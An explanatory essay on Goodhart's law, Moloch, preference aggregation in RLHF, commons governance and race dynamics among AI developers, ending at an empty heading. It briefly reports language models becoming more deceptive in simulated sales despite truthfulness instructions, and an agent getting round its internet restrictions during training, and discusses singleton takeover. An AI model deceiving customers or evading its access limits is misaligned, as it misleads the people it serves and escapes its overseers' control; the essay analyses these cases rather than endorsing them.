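# Goodhart's Law and Moloch: Optimising for the Preferences of Many Agents

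## What a shared objective is, and how measures and races go wrong

Goodhart's law and Moloch describe two ways people can work hard towards something they value and lose it. A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone optimises in place of the thing actually valued. Goodhart's law is that a proxy tends to stop tracking that thing once the optimising begins. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, put it forward in 1975, half as a joke. In 2014 the writer Scott Alexander gave the name Moloch to competition in which each party sacrifices a shared value to keep up and all end up worse off.

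Goodhart's Law and Moloch both matter to anyone who has to act for many people, such as a town council, a health ministry or a company that trains a chatbot on the judgements of thousands of users. None of them can observe what all those people value, so they work from a stand-in, usually votes, ratings or a weighted sum. Much depends on how they build the stand-in and how hard they optimise for it. The vocabulary for these problems comes from economics, machine learning and social choice theory, the mathematical study of rules that turn many preferences into one decision.

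### A town budget

An invented town of 1,000 residents has £9 million a year to spend on roads, schools and a clinic. The council has handed the decision to a software system. Residents rate each of three plans from 0 to 10, and the system adopts the plan with the highest average rating. "Roads" puts £5 million into roads and £2 million into each of the other services, "Schools" does the same for schools, and "Even" gives every service £3 million.

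| Group | Roads | Schools | Even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 450 drivers | 10 | 4 | 6 |
| 400 parents | 4 | 10 | 6 |
| 150 clinic patients | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| Average over all residents | 6.40 | 6.25 | 6.15 |

A preference is a ranking. The drivers, for example, prefer Roads to Even and Even to Schools. A utility is a number attached to each option, higher for the options a person prefers. Representation theorems, the most famous of which is by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944), show that a utility function can represent any preference ordering that obeys certain axioms of rationality. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) explains this result but argues against relying on it too heavily, since real people break the axioms and hold values that do not convert neatly into one another.

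The theorems also cover only one person at a time, so they don't show whether a driver's rating of 10 represents a stronger preference than a patient's 7. A town that averages ratings has chosen to treat everyone's numbers as being on the same scale.

The average rating is the town's aggregate objective, meaning a single goal or score built from the preferences of many agents. An agent is anything that has preferences and can act on them, such as a person, a firm, or perhaps a program. The average is also a proxy, because the town cares how well its residents' lives go but the system has only their ratings. This example assumes for now that those ratings are honest. Roads wins, although 550 of the 1,000 residents prefer Even, and the clinic's patients give Roads a 2. The arithmetic is correct, but the town chose a rule that lets drivers' strong preferences outweigh everyone else's milder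 ones, and a different plan would have won under a different rule.

### Bargaining with rivals and caring about bystanders

The result depends just as much on who gets a form. "Cosmopolitan" describes an agent, or an objective, that gives weight to every agent whose interests matter, including the powerless and those its builder dislikes. The essay *In the Name of All That Needs Saving* compares a cosmopolitan agent with a despotic one. Each builds a singleton, a single decision-maker that no rival can challenge. The despot uses it to satisfy its own desires, while the cosmopolitan spends part of its resources on things it will never see, or even dislikes, because someone else wants them.

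In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because a clever despot also shares. Before the contest ends, it does not know whether it will win, so it has reason to agree with the other contenders that the winner will leave something for the losers. Suppose the town's drivers' association and parents' association have even chances of taking full control of the budget, and each would spend all £9 million on its own service. They agree that the winner will give £3 million to the loser's service. Each service then gets either £6 million or £3 million, instead of £9 million or nothing. An association that values the first few million more than the last few is better off with this deal.

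The clinic's patients get nothing from this pact because they had no chance of winning and therefore nothing to trade. The essay calls the partners in such a pact "allies, not friends", based on how they would act across all the ways the contest could have gone. An observer who saw only the year in which the drivers won and paid for schools might well call them generous. A cosmopolitan winner would fund the clinic as well, even if it had been certain of victory from the start. People who agree on being cosmopolitan still disagree sharply about how much weight each party should get.

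### How comparisons become a reward

Developers of language models build an aggregate objective as well, usually from comparisons. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people pick the better of two answers to the same request. A second model, the reward model, learns from thousands of these choices to score any answer, so that the answers people picked tend to score higher than the ones they rejected. Developers then train the language model further to give answers that score well.

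The middle step needs a theory of how choices relate to utilities. The most common one, according to Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, is Boltzmann rationality, which makes the probability of choosing an option proportional to the exponential of its expected utility. For two options A and B it comes to

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(U(A) − U(B)))).

The parameter β measures how reliably people choose what they prefer. When β is zero, they choose at random, and as β grows without limit, the probability that they choose the option they prefer approaches 1. Given people's choices, the training procedure looks for the scores that make those choices most likely.

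Suppose the town uses the same procedure, and every resident compares every pair of plans once and answers honestly. Even beats Roads by 550 to 450 and Schools by 600 to 400, and Schools beats Roads by 550 to 450. With β set to 1, the best-fitting scores are about 0.20 for Even, −0.07 for Schools and −0.13 for Roads (only the gaps between them mean anything). These scores rank the plans in exactly the reverse order of their average ratings. Each answer counts equally, however much the resident gains or loses, so a driver who loses four points when the town moves from Roads to Even counts as much as a parent who gains two.

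The formula also treats the minority's preferences as noise around one shared utility, because it models a single chooser who sometimes makes mistakes. But the 450 residents who preferred Roads to Even are drivers, and they would give the same answer tomorrow. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue more generally that applied alignment methods typically pool many individuals' preferences and overlook how diverse and contested their values are.

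### Goodhart's law

So far the residents' answers have been accurate, and nobody has put pressure on them. Goodhart came to his law after an equation of his own stopped working. In *Whither Now?*, Goodhart (1997) recalls that the Bank of England asked him to find out whether the public's demand for money was predictable. The resulting 1970 paper reported a fairly stable relationship between the quantity of money people held, their incomes and interest rates. The relationship held for narrow money (M1) and for £M3, a broad measure that included interest-bearing deposits. The Bank preferred £M3 as its main gauge, and used the finding as one argument for abolishing direct limits on bank lending. If the demand for money was stable, interest rates alone ought to be enough to control it.

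The new regime began in 1971, and over the next two years £M3 grew far faster than the equation predicted. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributes a large part of the equation's failure to the reform, which encouraged banks to compete for deposits by offering interest rates so high that some borrowers could arguably profit by redepositing their loans. The equation for M1 kept working. Goodhart noticed that equations of this kind also performed poorly in most developed countries between 1972 and 1974, and that the worst breakdown almost always came in the measure the central bank had chosen as its preferred indicator.

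At a conference in Sydney in July 1975, Goodhart turned the observation into what he calls a "jocular footnote". According to the Reserve Bank of Australia (1990), his paper there on the British experience of monetary management was the first to mention the law. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, give the original formulation, that a pattern found in past data tends to break down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes".

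The British episode is only suggestive evidence for a law. The Bank began to rely on the equation and lifted the lending limits at about the same time, so we cannot tell which change broke it. Margaret Thatcher's government later made £M3 the centrepiece of its strategy despite the Bank's warnings, and in June 1980 the measure rose by nearly 5% in a month, more than double the Bank's forecast. The surge in incomes that should have followed never came. But the authorities had just removed a control on the banks, so the cause is again unclear.

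The term is now used more broadly. Manheim and Garrabrant define a Goodhart effect as one where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse, and they sort these effects into four kinds. They add that the danger grows with the power used to optimise the proxy. This power can be called optimisation pressure, meaning how strongly a process selects for high scores, measured for instance by the number of options it searches.

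Hospitals are a clearer example than money. In May 2009 the New Zealand government announced that emergency departments must admit, discharge or transfer 95% of patients within six hours. *Implementing performance improvement in New Zealand emergency departments* traces this target to overseas studies linking long waits and overcrowding with higher mortality. According to *Beyond Targets*, the aim was to prevent inappropriately long waits, but the target can be a poor measure of that. A department that keeps 95 patients for just under six hours and five for twenty hours meets the target, while one that keeps 90 patients for an hour and ten for seven hours misses it.

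*Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* reports that hospitals gamed the target in the years after its introduction, and became more adept at this the longer it was in place. Senior managers' strategies may have mattered far more than individual clinicians' morals. Targets can still be useful. England introduced a similar one in 2001, and official monitoring showed hospitals meeting it by 2004, while waiting times did not improve in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, which had no such target. This comparison relies on the figure that English hospitals had reason to manipulate, so it probably overstates the policy's benefit somewhat. *Beyond Targets* also accepts that studies of perverse effects found real improvements.

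The town's ratings can fail even if every resident is honest. Suppose the roads budget also pays for the drains under the streets. A million pounds of resurfacing raises the average rating by 0.4, while a million pounds of work on the drains raises it by 0.1, because hardly anyone notices a drain until it floods. If the system only compares three plans drawn up by the town's engineers, all of which include adequate drains, it will choose a plan with adequate drains. But if it searches every possible division of the money for the highest average rating, it will choose the one that spends nothing on drains.

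### The prisoner's dilemma and Moloch

Things can go wrong in another way when nobody's measure is faulty. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma. In the version told in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and hold them in separate cells. A prosecutor makes both the same offer. If one confesses and the other stays silent, the one who confessed goes free and the other serves serious time. If both confess, both are convicted but get early parole, and if both stay silent they receive token sentences on a firearms charge. Filling in some illustrative numbers gives this table:

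| | Cinque stays silent | Cinque confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **Tanya stays silent** | 1 year each | Tanya 10 years, Cinque free |
| **Tanya confesses** | Tanya free, Cinque 10 years | 5 years each |

Tanya serves less time by confessing, whatever Cinque does: none instead of one year if Cinque keeps quiet, and five years instead of ten if Cinque confesses. Cinque faces the same choice. So both confess and serve five years, though each would have served only one if both had kept quiet. Neither can get a shorter sentence by changing only their own choice, so the outcome is a Nash equilibrium. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher had two colleagues play the game a hundred times in a row in early 1950. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Albert Tucker later added the prison sentences to explain it to an audience of psychologists.

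Two neighbouring towns that want to attract the same employer face the same kind of choice as the prisoners. Either can fund a business tax cut by taking £1 million from its clinic. If neither cuts, life in each town is worth 6 to the average resident. If only one cuts, it wins the employer and life there rises to 7, while life in the other town drops to 3. If both cut, the employer has no reason to favour either, both clinics have lost £1 million, and life in each town is worth 4. A council that reasons as Tanya did will cut.

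Moloch is the name for this pattern when it repeats across many players and many rounds. Players get a chance to give up some other value for a competitive edge. Those who take it prosper, the rest have to follow or drop out, and everyone ends up in about the same relative position as before. Language Log's *"Moloch's bargain"?*, an October 2025 post on a linguistics blog, traces the name's history. Moloch was a god in the Hebrew Bible whose worshippers were said to sacrifice children. Allen Ginsberg used the name 39 times in the second part of his 1955 poem *Howl*, for a civilisation of prisons, smokestacks and money, and Alexander took it from Ginsberg for his essay "Meditations on Moloch" of 30 July 2014. In the essay, Alexander asks who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. He does not believe in the demon, but he finds the personification useful because it shows how little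 the system resembles an agent with a will of its own.

### Two routes to loss

The neglected drains and the poorer clinics are different kinds of loss. The drains are neglected because a single optimiser, with no rival, optimises a flawed aggregate. Its score rises while the town gets worse, and a more accurate score or a less exhaustive search would help. The clinics get poorer because many optimisers compete with each other, and better measurement would not help. Even if both councils knew exactly what their residents want, they would still cut, because each would lose out by being the only one that didn't.

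A poor measure and a race can also occur together. Batu El and James Zou, whose 2025 abstract is reproduced on Language Log, optimised language models to win over simulated customers. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, even though the models were explicitly instructed to stay truthful. Customers' approval was a poor proxy for honest selling, and competition pushed the models to optimise for it. These are relative changes in a simulation, so they are little evidence of the size of the problem in real markets.

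The obvious remedy for the two towns is an agreement that each can enforce on the other, or a common authority that sets the tax for both. Such an authority would need an aggregate objective covering the residents of both towns. If that objective left out the drains, there would be no neighbouring town to compare against to see what was missing.

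## Deciding whether to replace competition with a shared objective

A common authority would benefit both of the towns that cut their taxes to win an employer, as well as most groups stuck in the same kind of race. But an authority needs an objective, and a bad objective does its own damage, so the first decision is whether to replace the competition at all. In *Meditations on Moloch*, Alexander (2014) makes the best-known argument for replacing it everywhere. He expects competition to erode everything people value unless a single optimiser with human values takes control of the whole field. His critics mostly accept that such races exist, but they dispute how often the races go that far and whether a single controller would be any safer.

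### A thousand fish farms

Alexander imagines a lake with 1,000 identical fish farms, each with a different owner. A farm earns $1,000 a month in clean water. Each farm's waste lowers every farm's earnings, including its own, by $1 a month, so if all 1,000 pollute, none of them earns anything. A filter stops one farm's waste and costs $300 a month. If every farm runs one, each earns $700 a month.

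Then an owner called Steve switches his filter off. He saves $300 and loses $1 to his own waste, so he earns $999, while everyone else drops to $699. The others start to copy him. When k farms have their filters off, each of them earns 1,000 − k dollars and each farm that still filters earns 700 − k.

| Farms without a filter | Each of them earns | Each filtering farm earns | Whole lake earns |
|---|---|---|---|
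| 0 | – | $700 | $700,000 |
| 1 | $999 | $699 | $699,300 |
| 400 | $600 | $300 | $420,000 |
| 700 | $300 | $0 | $210,000 |
| 1,000 | $0 | – | $0 |

A polluting farm always earns $300 more than a filtering one, so owners who copy the most profitable farm turn their filters off and never turn them back on. Once 400 have done so, Steve earns less than he did when everyone filtered, and he asks the other owners for a pact to filter. Once more than 700 farms pollute, those that still filter lose money every month and will eventually close, while the polluters still make a profit.

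Everyone except Mike signs Steve's Filter Pact. Mike then earns $999 a month while the others earn $699, which tempts them to leave. Each owner wants the pact to exist but would rather be outside it, and the pact has no penalty for leaving. An owner who leaves gains $299 a month and reduces the owners' combined income by $700, so a monthly fine of $300 would keep even a perfectly selfish owner in.

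### Four forces that slow the race

The lake is one of fourteen cases in the essay. In most of them, competitors give up something they value to gain an advantage, as the two towns did with their clinics. In another case, rats on an island of plenty spend their days making art until there are as many of them as the island can feed. One sect then gives up art to spend more time looking for food. Its members survive at a slightly higher rate than the other rats, and eventually no rat makes art, although most would have liked to continue.

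If that were the whole story, people would have lost art, leisure and decent wages long ago. Alexander gives four reasons why they haven't.

The first is excess resources. When there is more than enough to go round, those who spend some of it on things they enjoy can still survive. Physical limits help too. A slave owner who withholds too much food and sleep gets less work, which limits how much cruelty is profitable. Human reproduction is slow, which limits how fast any group can outbreed the others. Quiverfull, a Christian movement whose members have as many children as they can, has calculated that if it started at 2% of the population and averaged eight children to everyone else's two, it would make up half the population within three generations. The arithmetic is right, since the group would quadruple each generation, growing from 2 to 128 while the other 98 stayed at 98. But the calculation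 assumes that the children stay in the movement. If four in five leave, which is the rate given in the movement's own article for very religious children in general, each generation of members is only 0.8 times the size of the last.

The third force, which Alexander calls utility maximisation, is that many competitions reward pleasing people. A coffee plantation in Ethiopia has to grow coffee that Americans will buy and offer jobs that Ethiopians will take. The fourth is coordination, which he reduces to agreements plus some means of enforcing them. Governments, guilds, schools and groups of friends all have both, as when students enforce a rule against cheating by shunning cheats.

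Alexander expects technology to weaken all four forces. New inventions create new ways to gain an advantage by sacrificing something people value, and they remove the limits on the old ways. Minds that run as software could copy themselves instantly, without pregnancy or eighteen years of upbringing, and would soon use up any surplus. A plantation that picks its coffee with robots has no reason to keep Ethiopian workers content, and people without wages are no use to it as customers. Better propaganda makes it easier for politicians to please voters without serving them. Coordination is the one force that technology might also strengthen, since people can find one another online. But the coordinators need most of the power on their side, and Alexander thinks they would lose it to anything much more intelligent than they are. He forecasts an eventual outcome without giving dates, so the survival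 of art and leisure since 2014 is only weak evidence against his forecast.

### Winning as a proxy

The coffee plantation also shows how Moloch relates to Goodhart's law. Competition selects for profit as though someone had chosen it to measure how well the plantation serves people, though nobody did. Profit is a fairly good proxy for what workers and customers value, as long as they can see what they are getting and can go elsewhere. Alexander supposes that the growers discover a pesticide that raises the yield but makes coffee drinkers ill without their knowing the cause. Profit then stops tracking the customers' health, and growers who use the pesticide can undersell those who don't.

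With some invented figures, suppose a plantation can make four changes:

| Change | Effect on profit | Effect on workers and customers |
|---|---|---|
| Better drying sheds | +3 | +2 |
| Shorter route to the port | +2 | +1 |
| Hidden pesticide | +2 | −6 |
| Twelve-hour shifts | +1 | −4 |

Under mild competition the owner can stop after the first two changes, and profit rises by 5 and people's welfare by 3. If rivals adopt whatever pays, the owner has to make all four changes, for 8 more in profit and 7 less in welfare. Profit and welfare rise together at first, so a market can seem to serve people well for a long time before it stops doing so. The optimisation pressure consists of how many methods growers try and how quickly the less profitable growers go out of business.

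A council can add the neglected drains to its score, but a grower who notices that profit doesn't reflect poisoning can't change which growing methods succeed in the market. A government can change that by banning the pesticide or requiring a label, and the growers then keep competing under a better proxy. This is a much smaller step than replacing the competition, and most market regulation works this way.

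### The case for a single gardener

Alexander doubts that such repairs last, because the people who make them are competing too. Legislators who attack subsidies for corporations may lose donations to opponents who defend them. Officials compete for promotion and institutions for money. He thinks the only exception would be a ruler who had permanently won every such competition, so he considers absolute monarchy, but objects that Caligula was an absolute monarch. He sees a trade-off, because complete coordination under one authority risks another Stalin, while complete freedom from authority leaves every trap in place.

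One well-run country can't escape the competition by isolating itself either. Foreign armies, firms and ideas would still put pressure on it, and it could lose to them, join the race, or spend more and more on keeping them out. So the "garden", Alexander's word for a space that someone coordinates, has to cover everything. He takes the means from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Machines that design better machines might improve so quickly that the first project to build them would stay far ahead of every other permanently, and the result would be a singleton. If it had human values, it could end the competition and protect those values. Alexander thinks humanity would be doomed if several projects got there at the same time.

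The argument for replacing competition with a shared objective holds if every partial remedy fails, which is a strong assumption. A group that limits competition among its members needs protection only from rivals strong enough to threaten it, and a somewhat corrupt regulator may still ban a harmful pesticide. A central authority acting for everyone would also need an objective that combines everyone's values. The phrase "human values" doesn't specify that objective, and knowing that competition is dangerous doesn't help anyone write it.

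### How selfish the competitors are, and how hard-pressed

Nintil's *Slaying Alexander's Moloch*, a reply on a blog about economics and technology, attributes much of Alexander's pessimism to his assumption that competitors are entirely selfish. According to Nintil, making them 95% selfish instead would be almost enough for niceness to win.

Suppose a farm owner on the lake minds another farm losing a dollar as much as losing five cents himself. Switching off his filter gains him $299 and costs the other 999 farms $999 in total. He counts their loss as about $50, so he still switches it off. To keep it on, he would have to count each dollar they lose as about 30 cents. A cheaper filter would require less concern for the other farms. At $50 a month instead of $300, five cents would be enough.

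Nintil argues more convincingly that strangers rarely meet only once, and that people who expect to meet again can make cooperation worthwhile. Suppose every owner on the lake filters for as long as all the others do, and switches off for good after the first breach. An owner who cheats gains $299 in the first month and loses $700 in every month after that. Even someone who values each month's income at only a third of the previous month's would do better to filter. This arrangement is vulnerable to Mike, who may be careless or about to sell up. To punish him, the other 999 owners would have to ruin their own lake, and most of them would rather put up with a dollar's worth of his waste. Once they do, the next owner who considers cheating can expect to go unpunished too.

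People also talk to one another, which simple models leave out. Alexander describes a country where everyone must give themselves electric shocks for eight hours a day and must help kill anyone who disobeys or objects. Everybody hates the rules but obeys because they expect the others to enforce them. Nintil replies that someone would admit to hating the rules over dinner with their family, who don't expect to kill each other, and that households would then tell other households. This works where some people trust each other more than they fear the rule. Nintil concedes that sects and regimes like North Korea's, which control what people know, come closer to Alexander's picture.

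Companies sometimes stop competing as well. PayPal and its rival X.com agreed to merge in March 2000, when the heads of both had begun to fear a financial crash more than each other. Nintil counts the merger as a defeat for Moloch, and says the same of a cartel that makers of old-fashioned television tubes formed to shrink their dying industry in an orderly way. Both are odd evidence against Alexander, because the merger ended a race by putting both companies under one controller, and the cartel's members may well have been cooperating at their customers' expense.

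Alexander accepts that norms work, since they are part of his fourth force. But he answers that selection doesn't require most competitors to be ruthless. A sect of rats that limits its litters for everyone's good is replaced by the descendants of rats that don't.

Whether to replace competition with a shared objective depends on how intense the competition is. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Moloch Hasn't Won* traces despair about competition to an instinct that a competitor must make any sacrifice that would make it stronger, because someone else will. The instinct would be right under perfect competition, the textbook case in which many identical sellers earn nothing beyond their costs and any waste is fatal. Most competition is much less intense. For example, kingdoms don't reliably expand until they collapse, and coffee isn't routinely poisoned.

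The fish farms illustrate Zvi's point. When Steve turned off his filter, his waste cost each of the other owners a dollar, which didn't threaten their businesses. They turned off their own filters because they preferred $999 to $699, and any owner content with $699 could have kept filtering until hundreds of others had stopped. Alexander would call that margin excess resources and expect it to run out. So he and Zvi differ mainly about how long the slack will last, and for now Zvi has the better evidence.

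The dialogue *Meditations on Mot* contains a different complaint, that blaming our troubles on a lack of coordination explains no more than blaming them on a lack of technology. The complaint is fair when someone stops at the diagnosis. Enough coordination would give the owners a clean lake, and so would a cheap enough filter, but knowing this doesn't help them decide what to do next month.

### Commons without a ruler

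In *Governing the Commons* (1990), Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, describes long-lived arrangements in which the users of a pasture, fishery or irrigation canal ran it themselves. In the Swiss village of Törbel, families have shared summer pastures in the Alps for centuries. Under a rule from 1517, nobody may send more cows to the pastures than they can feed through the winter. A local official fines those who break the rule and keeps half of each fine, which gives him a reason to enforce it.

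The fishers of Alanya in Turkey, about a hundred of them, used to fight over the best spots. In the 1970s they listed fishing sites far enough apart that nets at one would not block the fish from the next. They draw lots for the sites every September. Each day until January every boat moves one site to the east, and after that one site to the west, so that all the boats get the same chances at the good sites. A fisher who finds another boat at a good site on his day will object at once, so the system hardly needs inspectors.

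Ostrom found that the arrangements which lasted had several features in common. It was clear who could use the resource, and the users had a say in changing the rules. The monitors answered to the users or were users themselves, and penalties started small and grew with repeated offences. The fish farms could copy this. If an inspector cost each farm $5 a month and the fine for polluting was $300, every farm would filter and earn $695, without anyone taking over the lake. In *Moloch*, Stuart Armstrong suggests that a small amount of coordination could also make some of the nightmare scenarios for the distant future much better.

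But Ostrom picked many of her cases because they had survived, and she also describes failures, some of them in other Turkish fisheries. Her successes mostly involve fairly small, stable groups who can see the damage coming and have to live with it. Many also relied on a state that at least left them alone. Alexander's objection about walls applies to them too, since Törbel's rule binds only the people of Törbel and would not have stopped an army that wanted the pasture.

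### The danger of one controller

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith discusses the essay in his series *Otherness and control in the age of AGI*. He thinks Alexander sees the danger of tyranny clearly but still accepts a good deal of it. Carlsmith notes that the case for doing so depends on open empirical questions about how much of a handicap goodness is in competition, even in the long run, and how well minds more intelligent than ours would coordinate if left to themselves.

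Carlsmith's main worry is that the gardener resembles the thing it is supposed to protect us from. People fear an AI that would take over the world to pursue its goals, and the proposed remedy is for someone else to take over the world to pursue better ones. If the AI's only fault is having the wrong values, then seizing control is not wrong in itself, and every contender who is sure of their own values has an excuse to try. People have learned to distrust that excuse, partly from twentieth-century dictatorships, and much of what they learned survives as individual rights, pluralism, and checks and balances. Carlsmith thinks these lessons are easy to forget in a theory that contains only agents, goals and power.

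He also doubts that every intelligent agent wants to rule. An agent that gains less and less from each extra resource has little reason to fight for all of them, and accepting power that comes freely and legitimately is very different from scheming to get it. Carlsmith does allow for one hard case, which Bostrom calls a vulnerable world, where by definition catastrophe follows unless civilisation leaves its present loosely governed state. Someone who believes we live in such a world may have to take risks that would otherwise be mad.

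A more practical problem is that Alexander's monarch would still be competing if he had to keep his generals happy. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and Alastair Smith argue in *The Dictator's Handbook* (2011) that every ruler depends on supporters who could install someone else, and that dictators differ from elected leaders mainly in needing fewer of them. An artificial singleton might need no generals, which would free it from that competition but also remove the last people able to stop it.

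Forethought's *Moral public goods are a big deal* gives a reason to prefer several powers that can make agreements over a single power. The reason concerns consensus goods, which nearly everybody values to some extent, unlike the particular things each person wants. Suppose ten rulers have £1 million each. Each values £1 million spent on a monument to himself at 1, and £1 million spent on curing a disease at 0.3, whoever pays. Acting alone, each builds a monument. If they can make a binding agreement, they all pay for the cure and each gets 3. But a single ruler with the whole £10 million gets 10 from monuments and 3 from the cure, so he builds monuments. Forethought tried several kinds of utility function and found that for most of them, coordination and a spread of power both helped raise spending on consensus goods. There were exceptions, possibly including people who give a fixed share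 of their money to each kind of good.

### Competition, a pact or a controller

The two towns therefore have three choices. They can keep competing, make a pact that covers only the business tax and includes a penalty for breaking it, or merge their budgets under one aggregate objective. Life in each town is still worth 4 if both cut the tax and 6 if neither does. Suppose that policing a pact lowers this value by 0.2, so a pact that holds gives 5.8. Suppose also that a merged authority gives 6 if its objective is sound and 3 if the objective leaves out something like the drains.

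The merger is better than competition alone if the objective has more than a one in three chance of being sound. To be better than a pact that is certain to hold, it needs a chance above 93%. If the pact is as likely to fail as to hold, and the towns go back to 4 when it fails, the pact is worth 4.9 on average and the merger needs a 63% chance. Alexander compares his gardener with unrestrained competition because he expects every pact to fail eventually. His critics think that many pacts hold, or hold for long enough, and that good objectives for everyone are rarer than he supposes.

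These averages make the merger look better than it is because they don't reflect how hard it would be to undo. Towns can repair a broken pact the following year, but once a singleton is in place, no rival can remove it. That is a reason to try the smallest remedy first and to watch for signs that it is failing.

| Choice | What speaks for it | How it fails | How the failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
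| Keep competing | Needs no agreed objective, and bad choices stay local | Competitors trade away whatever helps them win | Everyone spends more to stay level and says they would stop if the others did |
| A pact on one value | Leaves everything else alone, and members can amend it | Members cheat, or outsiders gain | Members put off inspections, and business moves to those who never signed |
| One shared objective | Ends the race and can settle many disputes at once | The objective omits something, or the controller serves itself | The score rises along with complaints about things it leaves out, and nobody can reverse decisions |

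### The race between AI developers

A pact looks hardest to keep where the winner might take everything, and AI development may be such a case. *Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2013) models several teams trying to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus s wins. The winner's AI is safe with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each other team, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's safe win as bad as the disaster.

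With two teams that know each other's capability, the result is easy to derive. Let the leader be ahead by Δ. If it chooses safety s, the other team can overtake by going just below s − Δ, and overtaking is then worth about s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e). The follower therefore stays behind as long as s is no more than Δ/e, and the leader can afford exactly that much safety:

s = Δ/e, or full safety if Δ/e is 1 or more.

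With enmity at 0.5, a leader ahead by 0.2 chooses s = 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If enmity rises to 1, the chance rises to 80%, and if it falls to 0.2, the leader can be completely safe. When the teams are level and there is any enmity, both drop safety altogether and disaster is certain, though either would have preferred almost any other outcome.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman found that adding teams can increase the danger. To their surprise, so can information, because the more teams know about their own and each other's capabilities, the more risk they take. This complicates the usual call for openness. Owners trying to keep a pact need to see each other's filters, but if teams are racing, knowing each other's capabilities tells them exactly how much safety they have to give up.

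Anthropic's change of policy in February 2026 fits the model closely. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but Semafor (February 2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that it would now do so only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. In the model, too, a developer's lead limits how safe it can be. The change also bears on Alexander's hope that one project will get far ahead of the rest, since a company that expected such a lead would have had little need to make pausing depend on it.

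OpenAI's conduct in September fits the model less well. One of its agents got round the restrictions on its internet access during training, and the company then said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models, though no pact required it to, as Press Trust of India (September 2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. OpenAI may have thought its lead was large enough to allow a pause, which would be consistent with the model. But the model also includes only one accident, at the very end, and omits smaller ones that embarrass a developer early enough to change its plans.

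The replies to "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay published on 12 September by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, fall between these two cases. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development...* (ANI, September 2026) lists the essay's three steps: outside evaluators working inside the companies, coordination across the industry on the pace of progress, and cooperation between countries. Anthropic committed to the first without waiting for others, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. That looks more like the repeated game than the one-off race, since each company can see whether the other keeps its word. But admitting evaluators probably delays a developer much less than deliberately slowing down would, and neither company promised to slow down on its own. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down,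 although Meta had held back a model of its own, according to *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026).

On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord with President Trump at the White House that provides for internal controls and outside auditors. It is voluntary and no court can enforce it (NDTV Profit, *'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...*, September 2026). The accord resembles Steve's Filter Pact with outside auditors added. The auditors are useful because violations have to be detected before they can be punished, just as Törbel's official had to count the cows before he could fine anyone. But the accord includes no fines, and no Chinese developer has signed it.

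## Deciding whose preferences count, and how much

The AI companies that signed the White House accord of September 2026 could leave everyone else out because they were agreeing on rules for themselves. An authority that runs everything under one shared objective can't do that, because anyone the objective leaves out has no influence over it and nowhere else to go. Whoever builds the authority has to decide whose preferences count, and how much.

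Any rule for weighting people's preferences also gives them a way to gain more weight. In the town that chose between Roads, Schools and Even, each resident's rating counted once, and Roads beat Schools by an average of 6.40 to 6.25. If 26 more people with the parents' tastes had registered as residents, Schools would have won. The parents' association might sign up grandparents from out of town, or persuade the council to let fifteen-year-olds rate the options. Some of those people may well deserve a say, but the association would be recruiting them for their votes, and the drivers would soon do the same. If the town counted households instead, families would register as several households. If it counted tax paid, the rich could pay more tax to control the budget. Residence, households and tax are all proxies for how much someone's preferences should count, and people will produce more of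 whichever one the town uses to assign weight.

*In the Name of All That Needs Saving*, the essay that contrasts cosmopolitans with despots, considers two tests for who counts. The first gives equal control to everything that reproduces itself. This is probably the easiest to express mathematically, but it rewards reproduction and is hard to apply to a person, since each of a person's cells also qualifies. The second gives control to whatever suffers from having no say. This is closer to what most people care about, but it requires a precise definition of suffering. Neither test settles how much control each being should get. The author would sacrifice three dogs for one human, but doesn't believe a true exchange rate exists to justify that number or any other.

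### Alice, Bob and two chickens

The essay works through such a disagreement in a universe of two humans, Alice and Bob, and two chickens. It separates how much control a person thinks each being should have from how that person would use their own share. For example, Alice may think an annoying neighbour deserves a say even though she wouldn't spend any of her share on him, and she may spend some of it on her house even though a house has no preferences.

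Alice and Bob would each spend 40% of their own share on themselves, 40% on the other, 10% on their house and 10% on the chickens. They differ only on how much say each human and chicken should have. Alice gives a human ten times the weight of a chicken, so if she builds the singleton, each human gets 10/22 of all control and each chicken gets 1/22. Bob would give each of the two humans and two chickens a quarter.

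The humans then give away some of their control. In Bob's universe each human ends up with 20%, each chicken with 27.5% and the house with 5%. The chickens end up with more than the humans because they receive gifts and make none. If Bob had been a despot and spent the whole universe on his own wishes, Alice would have got 40%. She is therefore worse off when Bob is a cosmopolitan, even though she wants the same things as he does.

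Alice could use her share of control to correct Bob's weights, for instance by giving the chickens nothing. But then everyone who disagrees with the builder has to use control for corrections, while the builder can use all of his for what he likes. The essay therefore looks for a way to combine the two schemes before anyone uses their share.

### Letting the members settle it

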